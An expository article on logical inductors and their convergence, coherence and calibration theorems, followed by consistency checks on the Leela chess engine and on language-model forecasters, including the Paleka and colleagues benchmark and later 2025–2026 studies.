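The first theorem about logical inductors is that every price converges, and its proof shows how the criterion works. Suppose the price of some statement falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price falls below 40 cents and sell it when the price next rises above 60, making at least 20 cents per cycle.

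This trader has to phase its orders in gradually around 40 cents, because an order that jumps from nothing to a whole share as the price crosses that point is not continuous. It also has to limit its holdings. A trader that bought 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after would profit every time, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

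Let h be the number of shares the trader already holds. Its order for the day is

(1 − h) × B − h × S,

where B rises from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and S rises from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from 55 to 60. Its holdings then always stay between zero and one share. Everything it buys costs at most 45 cents a share, and everything it sells brings in at least 55. If V is the total number of shares it has bought and sold so far, then

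cash ≥ 0.05 × V − 0.50 × (shares held) ≥ 0.05 × V − 0.50.

Whenever the price is below 40 cents, the trader finishes buying one share, and whenever it is above 60 cents, the trader sells everything. Each full cycle therefore adds at least 2 to V and 10 cents to the lower limit on the trader's cash. A share's value is never negative, so in every world the trader's holdings are worth at least its cash. It never loses more than 50 cents, and its gains have no limit.

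No logical inductor can have such a price. The same argument works for any other gap, and a price that never settles must cross some gap infinitely often. The criterion covers every fast trader, including one with the numbers 40 and 60 already written into its program, so the trader doesn't have to discover them.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other results in the same way, by describing a trader that would profit if the result were false. For example, they prove that the limiting prices are coherent. If the price of a theorem stayed at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the proof appeared and make 5 cents each time. If A and B can't both be true and the price of "A or B" settled at anything other than the sum of their prices, a trader could repeat the trick of Skyrms's gold customer every day.

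Logical inductors can price theorems correctly before the proofs arrive. This is more impressive than getting theorems right in the limit, which a forecaster could do just by waiting for the proofs. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each number n, the statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but the run might take far longer than n days. Even so, a logical inductor's price for the nth statement on day n approaches a dollar as n grows. If the price kept falling below, say, 95 cents, a trader could buy at those prices, hold at most one unproved share at a time, and make at least 5 cents whenever a run finished.

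The theorem requires only that the statements be true, provable and quick to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. A similar theorem covers the three statements that the program outputs 0, that it outputs 1 and that it outputs 2. The sum of their prices on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, even while nobody can tell which statement is true.

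A logical inductor can give a digit of π that no trader has time to calculate a one-in-ten chance of being a 7, which strict coherence ruled out. Let the nth statement say that a certain digit of π is a 7, and let the digit's position grow so quickly with n that no trader has time to calculate the digit. If no trader can pick out days on which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. If the price kept returning to 8 cents, a trader could profit by buying on the days it did, because about a tenth of the trader's shares would pay a dollar. The theorem assumes that the digits are unpredictable, which is plausible but unproved. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) did not know whether anyone could guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

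Logical inductors are also calibrated, with a qualification. Among the statements priced near 80 cents, the fraction that are true approaches 80% if it converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the fraction of true statements doesn't converge. They arrange statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. A forecaster that can't predict these digits should give each statement a probability of 50%. But each new cluster contains about 90% of all the statements so far, so by its end the fraction of true statements is either at least about 90% or at most about 10%. The forecaster therefore looks badly calibrated even though it could not have done better.

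A forecaster can also easily fake calibration by assigning 80% to some statements it is sure of, to offset others at 80% that turn out false too often. A stronger theorem rules this out. It covers every fast rule for selecting statements, including rules that use the prices. If the fraction of true statements in a selection converges, the average price converges to the same number.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

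Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors exist, by giving an algorithm that simulates a market of traders. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and each pair defines a trader. On day n it runs each program only for the number of steps its polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade that day. The list therefore includes every fast trader and no slow ones. Trader k begins on day k, so the algorithm deals with finitely many traders each day.

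Next, the algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every whole number b and gives that copy a budget of b dollars. If a copy's trades could bring its net loss above b dollars in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the trades back until they can't. A trader that exploits the market has some limit to its losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.

The algorithm then combines all the copies into one trader, multiplying the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can never lose more than $2, because the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. If any single copy made unlimited gains, the combined trader would too, since it receives a fixed fraction of those gains and loses at most $2 on everything else. The algorithm can therefore protect the market from every fast trader by keeping the combined trader from making unlimited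 gains.

It does so by choosing prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. Suppose that, at a price of p dollars, one part of the combined trader buys 2 × (0.9 − p) shares of a statement and another part buys 0.3 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. At 70 cents, the first part buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so the combined trader does nothing.

With many statements, an order for one can depend on the prices of all the others, so the algorithm needs a general method for finding prices. It uses a rule that takes a list of prices, adds to each the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, and cuts the results off at 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding shares to prices is odd, but the rule is continuous and its output is always a valid list of prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged.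 At those prices, the combined trader either doesn't trade a statement, buys it for a dollar or sells it for nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

Without the continuity requirement, some traders would leave the algorithm with no stable price. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader might buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must trade nothing at some price in between, and the algorithm can use that price.

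The algorithm finds approximate prices by searching through possible lists of fractions until it reaches one that limits the combined trader's profit on day n to at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. These amounts add up to at most a dollar over all time, so neither the combined trader nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

Nobody could use this algorithm in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal", and it isn't well defined until someone chooses the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's theory of induction, an uncomputable method of ideal prediction that has still influenced practical machine learning.

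No program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to recognise theorems, so better engineering can't remove every problem. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the statement's price would stay within that margin of a dollar if it had a proof. One could then search for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins. If the statement were provable, the search would eventually find a proof. Otherwise its limiting price would be below a dollar, so the price would eventually miss a margin, showing that no proof exists. This procedure would decide which statements have proofs, which is impossible. *ARCHES* lists two gaps in the theory, the lack of useful estimates of the computation needed and the lack of any upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do.

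### Bets that never settle

Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out that if a share pays only when a proof appears, its price measures the probability that the statement is provable, not the probability that it is true.

Such shares also undermine half of the Dutch book argument for additivity. Suppose a forecaster prices A at 30 cents, "not A" at 30 cents and "A or not A" at a dollar. A bettor who buys the first two shares and sells the third collects 40 cents up front. She must then pay out a dollar, because "A or not A" has an immediate proof, while A and "not A" may never pay her anything. She therefore has no guaranteed profit, even though the prices of A and "not A" add up to only 60 cents. If those two shares were priced at 70 cents each, she could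 still guarantee a profit by selling both for $1.40, because she would have to pay out a dollar on at most one of them.

When shares are valued in plausible worlds, a share of A and a share of "not A" are together worth a dollar even if neither ever pays, because every plausible world makes exactly one of the two true. A trader that bought the pair every day for 60 cents would therefore exploit the market, though it might only ever profit on paper.

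Whether this is a real fault in the prices depends on what a Dutch book is supposed to reveal. If the concern is that the forecaster will lose money, the fault matters little, because the trader never gets paid. If the loss is only a sign that the forecaster values the same thing in two ways, as Skyrms holds, the prices are still inconsistent, because the pair and the dollar are worth the same in every world. Constructivists in the philosophy of mathematics, who tie truth to proof, could reject even that equivalence.

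Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have other complaints about logical induction. Its prices depend on a chosen set of axioms, and it doesn't explain why anyone should trust those axioms in particular. Their objection that it fails to connect "some number has property F" with statements about particular numbers is too strong. The deductive process eventually publishes the theorem that if 5 has the property then some number does, and limiting coherence then makes the price of the "some number" statement at least as high as the price of the statement about 5. However, even if every particular number provably has the property, the price of "every number has property F" need not approach a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that no computable method with coherent limits can guarantee that it will.

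Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose to settle every bet with a game. For example, the statement that some number is at least as large as every number is false, but a market that checked only the numbers up to some limit would always settle it as true, because the limit is at least as large as every number checked. In the game, the holder of a share in the statement must name a finite set of candidates, and an opponent then names a finite set of numbers to test them against. If the holder names every number up to a million, the opponent names a million and one and wins. After the last move, only a calculation remains, so the bet always settles.

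The drawback is that the price now depends on whether traders can find winning moves, and traders no longer have an incentive to bid up to their own probability that the statement is true. Some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule can converge to the right payout for every statement if statements can alternate four times between "there is" and "for all".

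### Learning from rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid unsettled bets by judging an agent on the rewards it receives. They start with a choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should just calculate the digit and choose accordingly. An agent that can't do so should presumably take the 0.6, and Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory that explains why.

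Their agent faces an endless series of such choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives the reward. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. The first is that its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. The second concerns hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. If a fast hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must follow its recommendation infinitely many times. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, over those trials, the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

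Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a reward equal to a new, remote binary digit of π and a known reward x. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. This promise is always met, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, they average 0.5, which exceeds the promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for every other promise below 0.5. In the limit, the agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of x and 0.5, and since it may not overestimate, it must earn that much too. To do so, it must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known reward when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

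More generally, if one option always guarantees a minimum reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. An agent that could always refuse a losing package of bets would therefore learn to stop losing, and in this sense it avoids Dutch books in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that it may do badly before then. It need not start with 50/50 odds on digits of π, and they hold that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on a single question such as Goldbach's conjecture.

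Heuristic estimators are meant to address single questions more directly than logical induction does. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts the two approaches. Logical induction gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, whereas a heuristic estimator would weigh the arguments about a particular quantity and presume that two expressions are independent until an argument shows otherwise. Logical induction remains a standard reference point, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it to mathematicians as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

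### What a finite set of answers can show

A researcher can't use the logical induction criterion to test a real system, because no finite record of the system's prices can show whether it meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a system is a logical inductor. A system could price "1 + 1 = 2" at $0 and "1 + 1 = 3" at $1 for its first million days and still meet the criterion, provided it then switched to the prices of a logical inductor. A system that quoted flawless prices for a million days and nonsense from then on would fail.

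The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct limits each trader's winnings, but the limits are too loose to be useful. The combined trader gains less than $1 and loses at most $2 on all the other copies, so the copy of trader k with budget b can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of $1, the limit is $12 for the first trader on the list and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth. Even a trader that only compares a statement with its negation might come much later on the list than that.

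The criterion is better understood as a definition of good reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner uncertain about mathematics. They built their algorithm to satisfy two, computability and resistance to fast exploiters, and found that ten more followed, including calibration and limiting coherence. This is good evidence that exploitability is connected with other faults in reasoning. It doesn't show how strong the connection is for a system that answers a few hundred questions, because the theorems allow any amount of bad reasoning before these properties hold.

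The definition also changes what should count as a fault. A logical inductor may miss consequences that take a long time to find, which would be incoherent under de Finetti's theorem, but it can't forever miss a pattern that a fast program could use to make money. To get a number, a researcher still has to choose a finite list of statements and a bettor with fixed powers, and the theorems' guarantees then no longer apply. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a practical version in which a few very fast traders bet on statements from a narrow subject and standard optimisation methods find approximately stable prices. They left it to experiment whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns.

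## Consistency checks on a chess engine and on language-model forecasters

Researchers can run such a test on a real system using chess. If both sides play perfectly, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so its true value is a mathematical fact. Nobody can calculate that value for most positions, so chess engines estimate it. The best engines play far better than any human, so no human can grade their estimates. But anyone who knows the rules can see that certain positions must have the same value, such as a position and its copy with the two players' roles swapped. If an engine values them differently, it is wrong about at least one.

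In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built a general method on this observation. A researcher picks inputs with a known relation between them, which implies a rule that the true answers must obey even if nobody knows them. The researcher then checks whether the system's answers obey that rule. Fluri and colleagues call this a consistency check. The comparison of the two treaty forecasts, for 2040 and 2050, was a simple example. Software engineers have long used the same idea, which they call metamorphic testing. For example, a program that calculates sines should return the same number for 30° and 150°, and a tester can check this without knowing the sine of either.

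A failed check proves that the system has made an error, though not which of its answers is wrong. Passing a check proves much less, because an engine that called every position a draw would pass every check that Fluri and colleagues ran on chess engines.

### A superhuman player's mistakes

The experiments mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Its evaluation of a position runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. In most experiments, the engine searched 400 positions before giving an evaluation.

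Fluri and colleagues checked four rules. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, the rules of movement are the same in every direction, so rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation. Such positions are rare in real games, so they generated 200,000 at random, giving both sides the same four pieces, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation across seven rotations and reflections. The other three checks used 400,000 positions from master-level games. Swapping White's and Black's roles should not change the evaluation for the player to move. Playing a forced move (the only legal one) should not change a player's prospects, and neither should playing the move the engine considers best.

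| Check | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Engine's best move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players' roles swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), turning the board changed the evaluation by more than half the distance between a draw and a win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate.

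Some disagreements in the table count against the engine more than others. After a move, the search starts one step further into the game and can reach later positions, so a changed evaluation may only reflect new information. A logical inductor may also make this kind of mistake when a consequence takes a long time to find. Disagreements after a rotation are harder to excuse, because rotating the board reveals nothing new and a beginner can see that the two positions are equivalent. However, the rotated positions were artificial, and the engine may never have processed anything like them.

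An engine with these faults can still beat every human because it only needs to make fewer or smaller mistakes than its opponent. Suppose an engine faces 30 middle-game decisions per game, and its evaluation jumps by more than 0.5 after its own best move in 0.03% of positions. Such a jump will occur in about one game in a hundred, and the opponent must then find the right reply to exploit it. A record of wins therefore reflects the average quality of the engine's decisions and gives little information about the worst of them.

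Engines of equal strength can also differ in consistency. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, can evaluate positions with either a neural network or an older formula written by human experts. Fluri and colleagues gave each version enough search to match Leela's playing strength, which meant searching about 81,000 positions with the network and 4.1 million with the formula. After the recommended move, the network version's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of test positions, compared with 1.6% for the formula version. When Fluri and colleagues cut the formula version's search to 81,000 positions, its rate rose to 4.4%. The formula version's greater consistency therefore seems to come from its extra search rather than from the formula itself.

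More search helped Leela too, but slowly. Examining 3,200 positions instead of 400 cut the rate of disagreements above 0.05 after its recommended moves from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the rate of those above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.03%. On logarithmic scales, failures fell in nearly a straight line as search increased, so each doubling removed a similar fraction of those left.

### Looking for failures on purpose

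Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm. They began with 1,000 random positions without pawns and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when they rotated the board 180°. The algorithm then selected high-scoring positions, exchanged pieces between pairs of them, and made small random changes, such as moving a piece to a neighbouring square. It repeated this for up to 20 generations, then started again with new positions, until it had tested 50,000 positions in total.

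With Leela's search set to 1,600 positions, random sampling found disagreements above 0.75 in 0.01% of boards, or about five in 50,000. The genetic algorithm found them in 0.09% of its boards, and two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. Only 8.9% of its boards had disagreements above 0.05, compared with 15.0% for random sampling, because it searched for large disagreements.

Fluri and colleagues found a starker example of the same effect in a model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. When they paraphrased a random fact of the case, the model changed its prediction only if it had been close to undecided. When they paraphrased the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. A failure rate therefore depends on how the tester chose the questions as well as on the system, so a low rate on random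 questions doesn't mean that a determined bettor would find little to exploit.

### The first tests of language models

The language-model results from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts on 380 questions, with 1,220 variants in total. They checked whether the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to 100%, whether paraphrases got the same probability, and whether forecasts of quantities that can only move one way did so. The men's 100-metre record, for instance, can't be slower in 2040 than in 2036. The hardest check used Bayes' rule. The chance that a party wins both the US presidency and the popular vote equals its chance of winning the presidency times its chance of winning the popular vote if it wins the presidency. It also equals its chance of winning the popular vote times its chance of winning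 the presidency if it wins the popular vote, so the two products must match.

Each check had a score from 0 to 1, and Fluri and colleagues counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explains only part of this. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times, instead of phrasing it four different ways, the rate of strong violations fell from about 30% to 6%. Misreading explains some of the rest. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly and then gave the probability of the opposite event. A bettor could profit from such an answer, but it is weak evidence that the model has contradictory beliefs about the future.

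Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The last increase is only five more failures among 51 sets of questions, so it may be due to chance. Still, there was no sign that reducing inconsistency on negation had reduced the other kinds.

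In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real defendants, and to altered versions of each with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases, or 5%, it denied bail to the actual defendant but granted it to an altered version with a worse record. People may disagree about who should get bail, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but the test assumes only that an extra crime should not help a defendant get bail.

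### Ten rules for probabilities

Fluri and colleagues scored each check with a different formula, so they could not add up the results or say whether a paraphrase failure was worse than a negation failure. Paleka and colleagues (ICLR 2025) scored every check by the profit a bettor could guarantee against their logarithmic market maker, so all the scores have the same unit. They used ten checks. In the table, f(P) is the probability the forecaster gives P.

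| Check | Questions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P; not P | f(P) + f(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P; Q, which means the same | f(P) = f(Q) |
| Consequence | P; Q, which follows from P | f(P) ≤ f(Q) |
| And | P; Q; P and Q | f(P and Q) is at least f(P) + f(Q) − 1 and at most the smaller of f(P) and f(Q) |
| Or | P; Q; P or Q | f(P or Q) is at least the larger of f(P) and f(Q) and at most their sum |
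| And–or | P; Q; P and Q; P or Q | f(P) + f(Q) = f(P and Q) + f(P or Q) |
| But | P; Q but not P; P or Q | f(P) + f(Q but not P) = f(P or Q) |
| Conditional | P; Q given P; P and Q | f(P) × f(Q given P) = f(P and Q) |
| Double conditional | P; Q given P; R given P and Q; all three | f(P) × f(Q given P) × f(R given P and Q) = f(all three) |
| Expected evidence | P; Q; P given Q; P given not Q | f(P) = f(P given Q) × f(Q) + f(P given not Q) × (1 − f(Q)) |

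The rules for conditional questions need a new kind of bet. If P doesn't happen, the seller of a bet on "Q given P" refunds the buyer. Suppose a forecaster gives P a 50% chance, Q given P a 60% chance, and P and Q together a 20% chance, although the first two numbers imply 30%. A bettor buys a ticket on "P and Q" for 20 cents, sells the conditional ticket for 60 cents, and sells six-tenths of a ticket on P for 30 cents, which leaves her with 70 cents. She will keep 10 cents of that whether or not P happens. If P doesn't happen, she refunds the 60 cents for the conditional ticket. If P happens, she owes 60 cents on the six-tenths of a ticket, and the other two tickets cancel out, since each pays a dollar if Q happens and nothing otherwise.

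Some checks are easier to pass than others. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten. The forecaster fails the "but" check, which would require 50% plus 50% to equal 50%, and the two conditional checks, which would require 50% of 50% to equal 50%.

### Writing thousands of related questions

Testing a forecaster on these rules requires many sets of related questions, and language models wrote most of them. Paleka and colleagues started with two collections of questions whose answers were already known, so they could compare consistency with accuracy. They took 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, all due to resolve between May and mid-August 2024.

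The other collection came from news articles published in July and August 2024. Questions based on news stories tend to have the answer "yes", because journalists mostly write about things that happen. To correct for this, Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o change one or two details in each question. For example, a question about Tesla updating the software of cars in China became one about Ford doing so in the United States. This produced 4,763 variants from 221 originals. A model with internet access then found answers to 2,621 questions, with an error rate below 5%, and Paleka and colleagues used 1,000 of these.

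GPT-4o combined the questions into sets that fit the ten rules. Most random pairs are absurd, such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so Paleka and colleagues had a model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check.

Another model call then checked whether the questions in each set had the required logical relation. One example in the instructions is whether "at least half the world's population lives in Asia in 2050" implies "Asia has at least 3 billion residents in 2050". The implication depends on the assumption that the world will still have at least 6 billion people, so the verifier should reject the pair. Language models did most of this checking, so some faulty sets may remain, and each would count against the forecasters.

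All but one of the forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, 200 per check from the forecasting websites and 300 per check from the news. OpenAI's o1-preview answered only 50 sets per check because of its cost. Each question was asked separately.

### How large an inconsistency counts as a failure

Besides the bettor's profit, Paleka and colleagues calculated the score that compares an inconsistency with the random error of a hypothetical forecaster who runs simulations. They call this score "frequentist". If the forecaster runs n simulations and the true probability of an event is p, the variance of its error is p(1 − p)/n. For an event and its negation, with stated probabilities f and g, the two errors are independent and their variances add up. Dividing the discrepancy by the size of the combined error, and leaving out n, gives

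score = |f + g − 1| / √( f(1 − f) + g(1 − g) + 0.001 ).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecaster is certain of both answers. The conditional check works in the same way. If the forecaster gives a to P, b to Q given P, and c to both, the score is

|ab − c| / √( ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c) + 0.001 ).

The first term under the root is the variance of the product ab, ignoring very small terms.

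A set fails if the discrepancy is more than 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster who runs 400 simulations, which would happen to such a forecaster only about 1% of the time. The cut-off is therefore 2.58/√400 = 0.129. Answers of 50% and 59% to a question and its negation score 0.128 and just pass, while 50% and 60% score 0.143 and fail. The forecaster who gave 50%, 60% and 20% in the conditional example scores 0.18 and also fails. Paleka and colleagues chose 400 simulations so that this cut-off would nearly match their limit of 0.01 on the bettor's profit.

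The number of simulations only sets how strict the test is. It doesn't estimate how noisy any real model is, which Paleka and colleagues leave to future work. A model whose answers vary by ten points between attempts will often fail these checks even if its average answers are perfectly coherent.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues built 15 forecasters from eight models: GPT-4o (in two versions), GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some forecasters gave a number immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning.

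They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Bettor's profit, market questions | Bettor's profit, news questions | Frequentist score, market questions | Frequentist score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
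| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| And–or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

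The conditional checks did best, with correlations of at least 0.69 in every column. Negation, the most obvious check, did reasonably well on the market questions but had a negative correlation on the news questions, where forecasters that answered negated questions more consistently were, if anything, less accurate.

One possible reason is that a forecaster can do better on the simpler checks by staying close to 50%, which makes it more consistent without making it more accurate. The three checks that a forecaster can't pass by always answering 50% have correlations between 0.63 and 0.77 on the news questions. Of the seven simpler checks, only the "and" check has a correlation above 0.30. The pattern is less clear on the market questions, where the "but" check has a correlation of only 0.20 with the bettor's profit.

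These figures rest on very few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues excluded any whose Brier score was worse than 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. Their plots show 14 forecasters for the market questions and 12 for the news questions. With 12 independent forecasters, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.83 for the overall correlation of 0.49, and 0.23 to 0.91 for the conditional check's 0.71. The real uncertainty is greater because the forecasters aren't independent, since several are the same model with and without written reasoning. The conditional check's 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations for single checks, so some of it is probably luck, although the check's other three results make it hard to dismiss.

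Excluding the worst forecasters was cautious, because a model that forecasts worse than chance is likely to be inconsistent too, and including it would have made the correlation look stronger. But identifying these forecasters requires knowing the outcomes, so a researcher who uses consistency because the outcomes are unknown would first have to test the forecasters on older questions.

Even a strong correlation might show only that more capable models are better at everything. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their results with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The models' error rates on its college-level questions had a correlation of 0.55 with their Brier scores on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for the bettor's total profit over all ten checks were slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, but with so few forecasters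 that difference is negligible. The frequentist score's correlations were more clearly higher, at 0.85 and 0.66, but Paleka and colleagues don't test whether consistency still predicts accuracy among models of similar ability. It may not, since the two versions of Stockfish played equally well but differed threefold on one of the checks.

### Failure rates, and questions about 2028

All the models failed often, including those trained to reason at length. The next table gives results for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, as the share of sets on which the bettor's profit exceeded the limit. The last column gives the same share for GPT-4o with written reasoning, on separate questions about events up to 2028.

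| Check | o1-mini, market questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| And–or | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

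The rates for different checks aren't directly comparable. The consequence, "and" and "or" checks allow a range of answers, so even careless forecasts often satisfy them, while the other checks require two numbers to match closely.

Although o1-mini reasons before answering, it was less consistent than GPT-4o-mini on some checks. GPT-4o-mini, answering the news questions with only a number, failed negation in 43% of cases and paraphrase in 27%, both lower than o1-mini's rates, but it failed the conditional check more often than o1-mini, in 88% of cases. A model that reasons afresh about each question can follow a different line of argument each time, which would explain the trouble with paraphrases. However, Paleka and colleagues didn't repeat identical questions, so we can't distinguish this effect from ordinary noise in their results.

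The 2028 questions test forecasts whose accuracy nobody can measure yet. GPT-4o wrote them as if the date were 1 October 2024. One is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028, and another is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row. Paleka and colleagues turned 900 of the questions into 3,000 sets, 300 for each check. They describe the scores, with many caveats, as the best available stand-in for long-term forecasting ability.

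A benchmark without answers, unlike an ordinary one, gives a model no answers to memorise if its questions end up in the training data. Developers could still train a model to be consistent on these questions, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some of them secret in a future version. The benchmark may also get easier as 2028 approaches. One of their example conditional questions depends on the 2026 US midterm elections, which have now taken place, so a model that knows the result no longer has to weigh both possibilities.

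Few later models have been tested on this benchmark in published work. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used it to test Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after training the model to forecast.

### Newer forecasters

The best forecasting models have improved greatly since 2024. By July 2026, they had probably caught up with superforecasters, an elite group of human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Evidence is mixed on whether the models still fail simple consistency checks.

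*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on consistency checks. It compared possible outcomes of a single event, such as Bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000, and checked that the higher threshold never got the higher probability. It also checked sets of outcomes of which exactly one can occur. Keeping probabilities consistent is easier when they belong to one event than when each question arrives in a separate conversation.

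*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger errors. The forecaster was GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, with access to news searches. It answered 1,587 questions that ForecastBench had released between May and July 2026, along with related questions that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for each one. For an event and its negation, the mean squared error was 0.047, which means the two probabilities' sum was typically about 22 percentage points away from 100%. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the error was 0.22, or a typical gap of about 47 points. The forecaster also rated some events as more likely than broader events that include them, though by much smaller amounts. Yuan and colleagues then trained a second model to reduce these errors.

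This is hard to reconcile with FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, which reports that leading forecasting agents rarely fail such checks outright. The results may differ partly because FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tested newer models, and its agents spend several minutes on each question and read dozens of pages. But FutureSearch gives no failure rates for the simple checks, so the measurements by Yuan and colleagues are the better evidence for now.

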